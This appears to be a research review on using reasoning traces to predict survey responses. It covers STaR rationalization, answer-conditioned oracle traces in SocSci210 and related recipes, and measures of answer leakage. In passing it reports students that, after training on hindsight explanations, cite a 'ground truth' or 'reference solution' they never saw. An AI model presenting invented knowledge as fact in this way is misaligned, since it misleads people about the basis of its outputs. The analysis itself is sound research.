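Adding a reasoning trace can produce the same kind of conflict. In Kinzinger and Hartmann's study, thinking raised the correlation but not the accuracy of two models. Correlation adjusts for how spread out the predictions are, so a wider spread alone doesn't raise it. It also ignores whether the predictions are too high or too low on average.

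Small differences in prompts may also account for some of the disagreement. Moving the party to the front of the profile raised kappa on the oversight question by 0.161 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.122 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by only 0.017 for Gemini 3 Flash. When Huang and Lee reran two of their prompts one to two months later, the benefit of the formal style for GPT-5.4-mini on this question had grown from 0.057 to 0.125. The studies of reasoning all use different prompts, and most ran them in only one period.

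### Different kinds of reasoning

"Reasoning" can mean a few sentences that a chat model writes on request, or a long trace from a model trained to solve problems with checkable answers. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. The models predicted what share of human annotators would, for example, label a post as hate speech, see a positive emotion in it, or prefer one chatbot reply to another. The prompts contained the annotation guidelines but no information about the annotators.

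They tested 60 setups on five datasets. The setups combined five model sizes from 8B to 671B parameters, three kinds of reasoning, prompts with and without worked examples, and two ways of getting a distribution: the model either stated a percentage or predicted the most likely label ten times. The chat models, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer, answered either directly or after a prompted trace. The reasoning models came from DeepSeek's R1 series and were built on the same base models. DeepSeek trained R1 itself with RLVR on tasks such as mathematics and code.

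On items where annotators were closely divided, the reasoning models predicted better than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. But when chat models were compared with each other, prompted traces beat direct answers 70% of the time. The table shows the gap between the predicted and real shares of annotators on these items, averaged over all datasets and model sizes, so lower is better.

| Model and reasoning | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
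|---|---|---|
| Chat model, direct answer | 0.260 | 0.243 |
| Chat model, prompted trace | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| R1-series model, long trace | 0.246 | 0.264 |

The averages are less one-sided than the win rates. Without examples in the prompt, the reasoning models did better than chat models answering directly, but worse than chat models with a prompted trace. The reasoning models came last only when the prompt contained examples, and in that case the prompted trace helped the chat models very little. On a random sample of items, where annotators mostly agreed, neither reasoning nor chat models were clearly better.

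The kind of narrowing shown in the table of traces can't explain the poor results on divided items, because in these setups the model states a percentage, so a single trace can end in an even split. Ni and colleagues examined what the models wrote about 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart disagreed. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model concentrated on the guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model considered people's different backgrounds. Making the reasoning models think longer rarely produced a significant improvement.

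Training on problems with one right answer is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The four smaller R1 models were trained with SFT on R1's outputs, not with RLVR, and the chat and reasoning models may also differ in other parts of their training. The experiment also doesn't test the effect of rewarding exact matches on survey answers, since these models weren't trained that way.

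It is also unclear how far this applies when a model has information about the respondent. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which gave models detailed profiles, the 70B R1 model predicted individual answers about as well as the ordinary Llama model it came from. This is consistent with Ni and colleagues' results, because a model can be good at picking the most likely answer but bad at estimating how many people would give another one. When Ni and colleagues had models predict the most likely label instead of a percentage, the reasoning models identified the majority's choice better than the chat models in 62.5% of comparisons.

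How the models were asked for predictions mattered more than the reasoning. On the divided items, having a model state a percentage matched human answers better than sampling ten predictions in 98% of comparisons. Ahnert and colleagues also got their best group results by having models write out probabilities.

### What a summary of a person can add

A trace can only help a model use what is already in the profile. To study how this might work, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave models 816 people's answers to 20 questions about the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The models had to predict how the same people, all in China, answered nine other questionnaires on subjects such as stress and how people manage their emotions.

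In their traces, the models typically summarized the 20 answers in a short description of the person, such as someone sensitive, imaginative and prone to worry, and then predicted the other answers from that description. Liu and colleagues tested what the summaries contributed by giving five models the 20 answers, the summary, or both. All five predicted best with both and worst with the summary alone.

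So the summary lost some information but still helped when the model could also see the original answers. The traces show a similar loss of detail. Liu and colleagues compared the answers the models relied on with those that mattered most in a regression trained on the real data. The correlation between the two was 0.98 for which traits mattered, but 0.62 for which questions mattered within a trait.

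This experiment is closer to a test of whether a second look helps than a measure of the full effect of reasoning. The summaries came from traces that the models wrote when they saw only the 20 answers, so the condition without a summary may still have included reasoning.

The models also made people too consistent, with relationships between traits that had the right direction but were too strong. For Gemini 2.5, the correlations between personality traits and the other questionnaires were about 1.42 times as strong as in the human data. Across the five models and three conditions, greater exaggeration went with better prediction of individuals. Liu and colleagues think the models filter out noise in people's answers. That would help with ranking individuals, but a realistic simulated population would include the noise. Libovický found that Mistral was similarly too consistent when it reasoned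 about values.

### What counts as a direct answer?

The measured benefit of reasoning also depends on whether the model reasons anyway when it is supposed to answer directly. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, reviewed 20 published comparisons between reasoning and direct answers. In 16 of them, nothing prevented the model from writing out reasoning before its "direct" answer.

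They then tested how much this matters by comparing answers given after a requested trace with answers from two other conditions. In one, they asked models for only the final answer. In the other, they forced a direct answer by writing the opening of the model's reply and stopping the model after at most 16 tokens. They ran the main experiment on 29 open-weight models and tested six larger ones and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max separately.

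Qwen4-Max showed how large the difference can be. On competition mathematics, with its reasoning mode off, a trace raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with the answers it gave on request. Compared with its forced answers, the gain was 16.0 points. When asked for only the answer, it had written more than 16 tokens for 79% of the questions. If those long answers already had the full benefit of reasoning, only the remaining 21% could still gain from a trace:

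expected gain over requested answers = (1 − 0.79) × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points

That is close to the measured 2.7. In about one in five pairs of the 29 open-weight models, switching between requested and forced answers also changed which model gained more from reasoning.

Ariel and colleagues tested models on school mathematics, competition mathematics, a set of logic and language puzzles, and questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, but not on surveys. In the mathematics tests, models were more likely to write long answers when the question was harder. On the Wikipedia questions, a trace added a median of only 0.7 points, and the length of an answer no longer showed whether the model had reasoned. Survey prediction may be more like the Wikipedia task than like mathematics, because there is usually nothing to calculate.

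Many survey studies also allow little visible reasoning. Huang and Lee limited Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 16 tokens, the same limit as in the forced answers, and Moon and colleagues allowed 32 tokens for each final response. Ahnert and colleagues' structured formats restricted the model to the listed options, and their reasoning field still changed individual scores only slightly. Hidden reasoning in the direct answers is therefore unlikely to explain why the effects on surveys are generally small.

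Some comparisons, such as Wang and colleagues', still lack a baseline without reasoning, because the models wrote a justification even with thinking off. Such a baseline is also becoming harder to obtain, because the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer let users turn reasoning off.

A setting that appears to turn off reasoning may not do so reliably. Huang and Lee gave Gemini 3 Flash a thinking budget of zero, but Google's current documentation lists no way to turn off reasoning in Gemini 3 models. Usage records for one later batch of 10,200 requests showed no reasoning tokens, which suggests the setting worked there. In a pilot with 50 respondents, Gemini's predictions agreed better with people's answers under the default setting than with a budget of zero. But the two runs were almost five months apart, so the difference could come from a change in the model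 or from chance.

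## How are traces written by a model that knows the answer?

The models in the studies so far used the reasoning skills they already had. Using SFT to train a model to reason requires reasoning traces, which survey files don't contain. In the recipes below, a language model writes the traces, and it often, and in some cases always, sees the respondent's answer.

### Why show the writer the answer?

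Datasets rarely include people's own reasons for their answers or actions. Zhang and colleagues had human-written justifications for Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that pairs moral dilemmas with values such as the right to life, but none for OpinionQA. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 230,965 actions from Amazon shopping sessions, and shoppers had recorded no reasons for them. They also used a second dataset, OPeRA, which has only 604 explanations from shoppers for 28,904 recorded actions.

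Lu and colleagues therefore showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, the web page a shopper was looking at and what the shopper did next, and asked it to explain the decision. They included recordings of real customers thinking aloud as examples. If a shopper clicks on the filter for four stars and up, the explanation might be that they want comfortable clothes and so look for high ratings. Lu and colleagues want the trace to give the student a useful step between the page and the click, and don't claim that anyone actually thought this. Kolluri and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for adding reasoning to their own training.

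An invented reason can be useful if it connects something on the page with a likely click, because the student can learn that connection. But the student must be able to make the same connection later without knowing what the person did.

The writer could also guess each survey answer first, without seeing it, but many guesses would be wrong. Training on a trace that supports one option when the recorded answer is another teaches the student to ignore its reasoning. Discarding the wrong guesses would remove many of the people who answered unexpectedly. Showing the writer the answer avoids both problems and takes only one request per record.

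### Rationalization in STaR

The technique comes from work on arithmetic, school mathematics and common-sense questions. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted a model to learn to reason from datasets that list only questions and answers. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and started it off with a few worked examples. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes a trace and an answer for each training question.
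2. If the answer is right, the trace goes into the training set.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model gets the question again with the correct answer marked, and writes a new trace. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalization.
4. If the new trace ends in the correct answer, it goes into the training set too, but without the hint. The example then looks as if the model had found the answer unaided.
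5. The researchers train the original model on the whole set, and the resulting model starts again at step 1.

One example for step 3 is the question of where you put your grapes just before checking out. "CORRECT" appears next to "grocery cart" in the list of options. According to the trace, the answer should be a place that holds groceries before checkout, and a grocery cart makes the most sense.

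Without step 3, the model would learn nothing from the questions it gets wrong, and its progress would eventually stop. On CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, rationalization raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. The final model trained on unaided traces for 78.2% of the training questions and on rationalized traces for another 8.5%, so about a tenth of its examples were rationalized. On school math problems, rationalization added traces for only 0.5% of the questions and made little difference to accuracy.

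The effect of the hint can be written down. Let x again be the profile and question, r a trace and a an answer. A model that doesn't know the answer draws its trace from P(r | x). As Zelikman and colleagues point out, a model with the hint draws from P(r | x, a) instead. By Bayes' rule, the two are related as follows:

P(r | x, a) = P(r | x) × P(a | r, x) ÷ P(a | x)

The hint makes traces that lead to the known answer more likely, especially when the model would rarely have reached that answer by itself. In the example of the ten 42-year-old men, the model's traces without the hint lead to 0 in 80% of cases, to 1 in 15% and to 2 in 5%. If the model is told that a man answered 2, it writes only traces that lead to 2, each twenty times as likely as before. Over all ten men, it would write five traces that lead to 0, two that lead to 1 and three that lead to 2. The student would see these ten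 traces after ten identical prompts, which don't explain why the reasoning differs.

The formula also describes an idealized model that only selects among traces it might have written without the answer. A real model given the answer can produce reasons it would not otherwise have produced.

This hardly matters for the grapes and addition questions, because a good enough reasoner could work out the answer from the question, and the hint only saves it the search. But a respondent's answer can't be derived from their profile.

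STaR's filter is also weaker here. Zelikman and colleagues warn that questions with only two options yield many poor traces, because a model often guesses correctly and the filter checks only the final answer. They left open how to detect such traces. SocSci210 includes yes-or-no questions, and when the prompt contains the answer, a model can repeat it without any reasoning.

### The SocSci210 recipe

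Kolluri and colleagues leave out the unaided attempt, so their writer sees the answer every time. The writer is GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-4o. Its instructions cast it as an expert behavioral scientist who has to write a plausible, forward-looking trace that predicts what a respondent will answer. They also ask it to "explain how and why this person responded the way they did", using theories from the behavioral and social sciences. Three constraints follow:

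- The model must write as if it did not yet know the choice. It should describe the mental steps that a typical person with this profile might take on first seeing the question.
- The model must not let the answer leak into the trace. It gets the true answer only for "private verification" and must not quote it, paraphrase it or rely on it.
- The trace must be specific, avoid repetition and run to no more than five sentences, the same limit as in the reasoning prompt for untrained models.

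The prompt starts with the instructions, followed by the person's profile, the question with anything the person read or saw beforehand, and the true answer. The answer is between markers like those used for HTML comments, with another reminder to use it only for checking. A web browser doesn't display such comments, but a language model reads them like the rest of the prompt.

GPT-4o-mini then writes the trace and, on a separate line, its prediction. Kolluri and colleagues train the student to produce the trace together with the recorded answer. The student's prompt contains the profile and the question but no hint, as in step 4 of STaR. It also includes an instruction to answer as the respondent would, although the published example of a trace, about an electric car, refers to the respondent in the third person, as "the individual".

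The instructions combine two tasks that can conflict: predicting an answer from the profile, and working back from this person's response to what could have produced it. One trace can do both when the person gave the usual answer for their profile. But one of the hard cases that Ahnert and colleagues found is an extremely conservative strong Republican from Texas who voted for Clinton. If the writer received his record, the mental steps of a typical person with his profile would lead to Trump. To explain his actual vote, the writer would need a reason for choosing Clinton, and the profile contains little to base one on.

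The instruction to verify doesn't resolve this, because it doesn't specify what the model should do when the check fails. Suppose the trace points to Trump but the recorded answer is Clinton. If the model changes its prediction to match the record, it has relied on the answer. If it predicts Clinton but keeps the trace that points to Trump, the trace doesn't support the prediction. If it predicts Trump, it has followed the ban on using the answer but hasn't explained the recorded answer.

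GPT-4o-mini also can't check a prediction privately before writing the trace, because it writes its output once, from left to right, with no hidden draft. By the time there is a prediction to verify, the trace is finished. The true answer is in the prompt from the start, so it can affect every sentence of the trace. The model is instructed not to rely on the answer, but a reader can't tell from a fluent trace whether it complied.

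Every training answer needs its own trace, so the price of the model that writes them matters. If the 170 training studies are of average size, they contain about 2.3 million answers. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that traces from a more powerful reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o3, might produce a better student model. A more powerful model might follow the secrecy instructions more closely, and could use its hidden reasoning to make a prediction before comparing it with the recorded answer. It might also write more convincing arguments for whatever answer it sees.

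Kolluri and colleagues don't report filtering the finished traces for leakage, or even applying STaR's test of whether the writer's final answer matches the record. The secrecy instructions are the only safeguard they describe.

### Two later recipes

Zhang and colleagues stay closer to STaR, but a separate model, GPT-4.1 Mini, writes the traces for the student. As they describe it, GPT-4.1 Mini first reasons from the question and the group label alone. If it picks the group's most common answer, they keep the trace. Otherwise, they give it that answer and ask for a rationalization.

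The prompts in their appendix leave some doubt about how many traces came from each stage. One prompt asks the model to adopt the perspective of a person from the group, reason for a paragraph and then choose an option, which fits the answer-blind stage. But the only OpinionQA prompt they label as generating synthetic traces gives the model the group's most popular option and asks it to explain why that option is the most popular. In their introduction, they also call the synthetic traces "post-hoc explanations" and don't mention an answer-blind stage.

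The appendix doesn't contradict the two-stage description, since the labeled prompt could have been used only for the rationalizations. GPT-4.1, the larger model, picked the most common answer for 66.3% of OpinionQA test items without any training. If GPT-4.1 Mini did about as well on the training items, and the labeled prompt was used only for rationalizations, they would make up roughly a third of the traces. If the labeled prompt produced all the traces, they would all be oracle traces. The student's results therefore can't be clearly attributed to either kind of trace.

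The labeled prompt asks the writer to reach the conclusion naturally at the end of the explanation rather than open with it, but doesn't ask it to pretend not to know the answer. The task also suits hindsight better than the one in SocSci210, because it concerns groups. A well-informed model could use general knowledge to explain much of why liberals mostly favor more government assistance, whereas one person's rating on a six-point scale may depend on things that no one recorded. Still, a group's most common answer may lead by only a few percentage points, and the writer then has to explain a near tie as if it were a settled view.

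In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead studied how a model's own opinions change when its training data contain more answers from one group than from another, for example more from Democrats than from Republicans. They also used OpinionQA, but kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale. They then reworded each training question in 25 ways.

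OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote "the private reasoning a person does before answering a survey question" for each rewording and each group's answer. The prompt includes the option the person chose and requires 60 to 120 words of first-person reasoning that lead to it. The reasoning must not give the option's number, state which option the person chose, or begin with "I think" or "The answer is". It must also end with a complete sentence instead of trailing off just before the conclusion.

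GPT-5.4 receives no profile and no group label. It writes one trace for the Democratic answer to a question and another for the Republican answer, and the two requests differ only in the chosen option. Any systematic difference between the traces must therefore come from the answer. This would count as leakage in a study of how well models predict respondents, but here it is intended, because Liu and colleagues want the traces to carry the opinions they are trying to instill.

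They worried that the traces' wording might teach the model something beyond the opinions. For each pair of groups, they compared the traces' average length and number of hedging words, such as "perhaps" and "somewhat", and found no systematic differences. This check doesn't measure how easily a reader could guess the chosen option from a trace. They don't report filtering individual traces.

The secrecy instructions in these recipes differ considerably. A researcher could check most of Liu and colleagues' rules by searching the text for option numbers and banned openings. The rule in Zhang and colleagues' labeled prompt covers only where the conclusion appears. Only Kolluri and colleagues forbid the writer to rely on the answer. That rule is the closest to what a predictor needs and the hardest to check.

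| Recipe | When the writer sees the answer | Voice | Length | Instruction about secrecy | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues | After a wrong first attempt | Impersonal, in the style of the worked examples | No set limit | None; the trace may name the answer | Final answer must be correct |
| Kolluri and colleagues | Always | Behavioral scientist describing the respondent | Up to five sentences | Write as if the choice were unknown; do not quote, paraphrase or rely on it | None reported |
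| Zhang and colleagues | After a wrong first attempt, according to their description | Group member when answer-blind; outside observer when explaining the answer | Often 100 to 200 tokens | Do not open with the conclusion | Answer-blind traces must be correct; none reported for rationalizations |
| Liu and colleagues | Always | Respondent, in the first person | 60 to 120 words | Do not name the option number or say which option the person chose | None reported |

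## How can a trace give away an answer it never states?

Kolluri and colleagues published one complete oracle trace, and it follows their rule against quoting the answer. The respondent saw a picture and description of the Hyundai Kona Electric, a $40,000 car with a range of 250 miles that reaches 60 mph in about 6.4 seconds. They rated their first reaction to it as 1 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).

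That number never appears in the trace, but few readers would guess 4 or 5. The trace starts with the person's values, which "lean strongly towards traditional vehicles and fossil fuels", in line with a very conservative ideology. It then covers the price, the person's skepticism about climate change and the needs of a family of four, and ends with "Overall, these factors suggest a negative response to the product."

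Part of the effect comes from what the trace leaves out. Many buyers would count the car's range and acceleration in its favor, but the trace mentions neither, apart from a remark that the car's "technological aspects" may clash with the person's views. It also leaves out fuel savings. Everything it mentions counts against the car, including facts that could count for it. For example, a practical family of four might want a car that is cheap to run. The trace also presents the household's income bracket as a reason to worry about the price, without indicating whether the income is high or low.

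The attitudes are harder to judge. SocSci210 profiles can include ideology, party, income and household size, but they don't cover climate change or cars. GPT-4o-mini may have inferred the skepticism from the person's ideology, which would be a reasonable guess, or added it to explain an answer of 1. Kolluri and colleagues printed a placeholder instead of this person's profile, so readers can't check the trace against the profile. Either way, the student learns to write about the skepticism as if it were a known fact.

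The closing verdict is that the response is negative, which rules out most of the scale and leaves only 1 and 2. The strong language at the start makes 1 the more likely answer.

This doesn't prove that the answer influenced the trace. A model given only the person's ideology might have predicted a negative reaction and written much the same trace. Checking would require comparing this trace with those for equally conservative people who answered 4. If those traces favor the acceleration and never mention climate change, the answer is affecting which arguments the model writes.

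Deleting the words that reveal the answer doesn't remove this kind of selection. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) gave an 8B model medical cases with their diagnoses, had it write explanations, and trained a 1.5B student model on them. The explanations often included phrases such as "the ground truth is nemaline myopathy" (a muscle disease). The student also produced such phrases after training. It stated a "ground truth" in 33.9% of 2,000 test cases, although it was given only the case description, and 89.1% of these statements named the wrong disease.

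When Singh and colleagues filtered such phrases out of the training text, only 3 of the 2,000 test answers contained one. But in their worked example, the filtered text still describes the symptoms as "classic signs of nemaline myopathy". The filter removed the admission that the writer knew the diagnosis but left the reasoning built around it. The car trace contains no such admission, so this filter would leave it unchanged.

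### When does a trace contain too much?

An oracle writer draws its traces from P(r | x, a), where r is the trace, x is the profile and question, and a is the answer, but the student has to write from P(r | x). *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a mismatch between training and inference, and argues that it teaches students a confident, direct style of reasoning that suits a writer who already knows the conclusion.

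For surveys, we can state exactly when a trace contains too much. An answer-blind writer has only x and the randomness in its choice of words. Neither is connected to which answer this particular person gave, beyond what x itself implies. Once x is fixed, the trace and the answer are therefore independent:

P(a | x, r) = P(a | x)

P(a | x) is the true share of people with this profile who give answer a. No answer-blind trace can help an ideal reader do better than these shares, however clever the writer is. If a trace does, it contains information from the person's record. (The writer could also have memorized the record if the survey was in its own training data.) The average amount of leakage, in bits, is

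leakage = average over people of log₂ [ P(a | x, r) ÷ P(a | x) ]

This quantity is called the conditional mutual information between trace and answer. Of the ten men with one profile, five answered 0, two answered 1 and three answered 2. For them, the quantity can be at most 1.49 bits, the total uncertainty about their answers. It reaches that limit if the traces make each man's answer obvious.

The independence also fails if researchers have a model write traces without seeing the person's real answer but keep only those that match it, because each remaining trace then points to that answer.

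This test is less useful in mathematics, where the answer follows from the question. P(a | x) is then 1 for the correct answer, so the leakage is zero for every correct trace, including one that opens with the answer.

Researchers therefore look for indirect signs of leakage. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measure the share of traces that state the final answer within the first fifth of the text. The share was 26.6% when the model wrote without seeing the answer and 47.4% when it saw the answer and had to write a trace that arrived at it. This measure would miss the car trace, which never states the answer.

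Real readers don't draw every inference an ideal reader would, so a trace can improve their predictions without leaking anything. For example, a small model might not connect a conservative ideology with a dislike of electric cars, and a trace written without the answer could include that connection.

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, measured this kind of help in mathematics. They cut off a model's failed attempts at various points and let it continue, with or without a worked solution with its final answer removed. With the solution, Qwen3-1.7B reached the right answer 51% of the time, a gain of 13 points over continuing without it. Qwen3-4B gained only one point, apparently because the larger model needed the solution's steps less.

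A stronger reader should also need less help with a survey profile. But even the best reader can't tell which of ten men with the same profile answered 2, so leaked information would still help.

### Three stories about the same man

Suppose the ten men were asked how likely they are to buy an electric car, from 0 (unlikely) to 2 (likely). An oracle writer might explain the five zeros by saying that a man of 42 has settled habits, the two ones by saying that a man of 42 weighs his curiosity against the cost, and the three twos by saying that a man of 42 earns well and wants to try something new.

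All ten men are 42, so their age can't explain why they answered differently. Yet each story gives the man's age as a reason for his answer, and each sounds reasonable by itself. In the student's training data, all three stories follow the same prompt.

One might expect this to ruin the student's predictions, but it doesn't have to. Let W(r | x, a) be the probability that the writer produces trace r for a person who gave answer a. A student that learned the training data perfectly would write each trace as often as it appears there:

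S(r | x) = sum over answers a of P(a | x) × W(r | x, a)

After writing r, it would give each answer as often as that answer follows r in the data:

S(a | x, r) = P(a | x) × W(r | x, a) ÷ S(r | x)

Its overall share for an answer is the sum over all traces, as for any model that reasons first:

sum over r of S(r | x) × S(a | x, r) = P(a | x) × sum over r of W(r | x, a) = P(a | x)

The last step works because the probabilities of all the traces the writer could produce for a given answer add up to 1. Nothing else about the writer matters. Even if its traces were biased, invented or gave the answer away completely, the perfect student would still predict 0 for half of the men, 1 for a fifth and 2 for the rest, because it would choose traces at random in the right proportions and base each answer on the trace it chose.

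Related results exist for self-distillation, in which a single model acts as both teacher and student. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher, which also sees a reference solution, gives its own probabilities for each next word. Hossain and colleagues, and Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, both prove that the best possible student reproduces the teacher's predictions averaged over the possible hidden solutions. Even this student's training loss stays above zero, because it equals the mutual information between the teacher's words and the hidden solution.

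Training on traces written with the answer in view can be the correct method. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) aims to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, whatever trace leads to them. It shows that the right traces to train on are those the student itself would write, given that it ends up at the recorded answer. Each training step then raises the probability of the recorded answers, on average. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) builds a training method on the same idea. The SocSci210 traces don't meet this condition, because a different model wrote them under its own instructions. A perfect student would still give each answer the right share, but the training steps before that point aren't guaranteed to raise the probability of the recorded answers on average.

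In other fields, averaging over what the teacher knows can be harmful. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, cites earlier work proving that this "imitation gap" can lead to poor behavior. For example, an expert who knows which of three doors hides a prize will walk straight to it. A student that imitates the expert without knowing where the prize is will walk straight to a random door, when it should have looked for clues first. But a survey predictor has no further clues to look for, and distributional alignment requires it to choose answers at random in the right proportions.

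Leakage moves the student's uncertainty from the answer to the trace that comes before it. A student trained on bare answers spreads its uncertainty across the options as probabilities. With fully revealing traces, all 1.49 bits of uncertainty are in which story the student writes, and the story then determines the option. In the car trace, the direction is clear after about 20 of its 110 words.

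### What can still go wrong

If a perfect student would predict the right shares, any harm to real predictions must come from imperfect learning or from how researchers sample the student's output. The traces can also mislead people who treat them as explanations.

The student will probably learn imperfectly because SFT trains it on every word of the trace, while only a few words determine the answer. It can get very good at writing plausible paragraphs about conservative car buyers and still be wrong about how often such people answer 1. When it is trained on answers alone, the whole training signal concerns that frequency.

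Yang and colleagues describe another way training can go wrong. Each example pulls the student toward its own hidden information. These pulls cancel out on average, but training uses one batch of examples at a time, so the student can start to memorize chance links between questions and hidden information. When they trained a vision-language model by self-distillation, its accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. Meanwhile, it referred increasingly often to a "reference solution" that it couldn't see. Their theory concerns a teacher that provides probabilities for every word, so it doesn't transfer directly to SFT on finished traces. But a student trained on survey traces could similarly learn to associate an irrelevant detail, such as having no landline, with one of the stories.

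Sampling settings can distort even a perfect student's predictions. Kolluri and colleagues ran their open models at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely words even more likely. If the choice among the three stories depended on a single word, this setting would change the shares from 50%, 20% and 30% to about 61%, 13% and 26%. They also excluded the least likely words, but their cutoff would keep all three stories.

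The same settings would distort sampled bare answers just as much, but researchers can read a bare-answer model's probabilities for the options without sampling. To get equivalent probabilities from a model that reasons first, they have to generate many traces for the same prompt.

Treating traces as explanations is a problem even when the predictions are perfect. The student may predict 0 for a man of 42 and cite his settled habits, but it would describe three out of ten identical men as eager to try something new. A researcher who reads the first trace as an explanation may conclude that habit keeps such men from buying electric cars. If they used these traces to decide how to advertise the car, they would be relying on GPT-4o-mini's ideas about car buyers, not on anything the respondents revealed.

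### How to measure leakage

Peng and colleagues propose three measures, which they developed for long answers to chatbot requests. Short survey answers cause difficulties for each of them.

Lexical anchoring measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the trace. It counts only the answer's content words that are not already in the question, and gives rarer words more weight:

lexical anchoring = sum of weight × count in both trace and answer ÷ sum of weight × count in answer

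The count in both is the smaller of the two counts. If the question already contains every content word of the answer, the score is zero by definition. The car question does this because it lists the numbers 1 and 5 and the labels "Very negative" and "Very positive", so even a trace containing "the answer is 1" would score zero.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much easier the trace is to predict, word by word, for a model that sees the answer:

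trajectory anchoring = average over words of ( uncertainty about the next word without the answer − uncertainty with the answer )

The uncertainty is the entropy of the model's predictions for the next word. Suppose the three stories about the ten men are each 100 words long and differ in their first word, which determines the other 99. The uncertainty about the first word is 1.49 bits without the answer and zero with it. For the remaining words, it is zero in both cases. Knowing the answer therefore lowers the average uncertainty by only 0.015 bits per word, even though the trace completely reveals the answer.

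To save computing time, Peng and colleagues measure the difference at only five points, between 10% and 90% of the way through the trace. In this example they would get exactly zero, so a low score doesn't show that a trace is safe. The measure can still detect influence on the writing that isn't visible in the words. In their experiments, telling the writer to hide the answer lowered lexical anchoring but raised trajectory anchoring.

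Probabilistic anchoring is the closest of the three to the independence test. It measures what fraction of a model's initial surprise at the answer disappears once the model has read the trace:

probabilistic anchoring = [ log P(a | x, r) − log P(a | x) ] ÷ [ −log P(a | x) ]

Peng and colleagues set negative values to zero. In the table, a model starts with the true shares for the ten men. It then reads either a leaky trace, which brings its confidence in each man's real answer to 90%, or a blind trace supporting 0, which it weights too heavily.

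| Man's answer | Number of men | Probability before | After leaky trace | Score | After blind trace | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50% | 90% | 0.85 | 80% | 0.68 |
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 90% | 0.93 | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 30% | 90% | 0.91 | 10% | 0 |
| Average | | | | 0.88 | | 0.34 |

The blind trace contains no information about any individual man, but its average score is 0.34. It makes five men's answers look more predictable and the other five's less predictable, but negative values are set to zero. Without that rule, the average would be about −0.02. A score for oracle traces therefore means little without the score for blind traces on the same questions. Peng and colleagues use blind traces as the low end of their scale.

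A simpler method is to have a reader guess the answer from the trace. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), an explanation counts as leaking if a model can predict the answer from the explanation alone, without the question. With surveys, a reader might succeed simply because the trace repeats useful facts from the profile. It is better to give the reader the profile and question as well, and to compare the two kinds of trace:

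estimated leakage = accuracy with profile and oracle trace − accuracy with profile and blind trace

Even an ideal reader would get at most five of the ten men exactly right on average with a blind trace, but it would get all ten with a fully revealing trace. For a real reader, subtracting the accuracy with a blind trace removes most of the legitimate help a trace provides, as long as the two kinds of trace are otherwise similar.

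Judging traces by reading them is less reliable. *HEAL* (2026) has a language model label mathematical traces as shortcuts if, for example, they work backward from the answer or introduce it without deriving it. A judge can see a gap in a mathematical derivation, but no survey trace can strictly derive a person's answer, so a judge would find it hard to tell a guess from a rationalization of a known answer.

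### Planting a wrong answer

Another approach is to change the answer the writer sees. In *One Student, Many Teachers*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answer in a model's prompt with a random wrong one and counted how often the model's reasoning ended at the planted answer. A model that works out its own answer should rarely reach the planted one.

They tested this on multiple-choice questions with versions of Qwen3-1.7B. On 44 science questions, the model that was shown a wrong answer followed it 59.1% of the time, while its ordinary mistakes would have matched that answer 13.3% of the time. On 40 biology questions, it followed the wrong answer 62.5% of the time, against an expected 14.0%. A model they had trained for the task, whose prompt had no place for an answer, matched the wrong answer 15.9% of the time on the science questions and 12.5% on the biology questions,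 about as often as expected by chance.

The samples and the model are both small, so GPT-4o-mini might be easier or harder to mislead. The test also checks only the final answer, so the result would look the same if a model wrote an honest trace and then switched to the planted answer in the last line.

The test Ma, Zhu and colleagues used would suit surveys well, though they did not run it on any. GPT-4o-mini could write five traces for a single respondent to the car question, given a different answer from 1 to 5 each time. A reader would then see the traces without their final predictions and guess which answer belongs to which trace. If GPT-4o-mini had followed the instruction not to rely on the answer, the reader would be right about one time in five.

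This version has two advantages over the other measures. It doesn't require the true shares P(a | x), which nobody knows for SocSci210. It also works with readers of any skill, because the profile and question are the same for all five traces and can't help anyone tell them apart. But the result wouldn't directly show how much the actual training set leaks, because some planted answers would be very unusual for the profile, and the writer may need to invent more to justify those than to justify the typical answers that make up most of the data.

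### Leaky training data and inflated test scores

Leakage in the training traces doesn't by itself make a student's test scores misleading. Kolluri and colleagues' student gets only the profile and question at test time and writes its own trace. Its scores therefore reflect what it can do without the answer, including any harm or benefit from training on the oracle traces.

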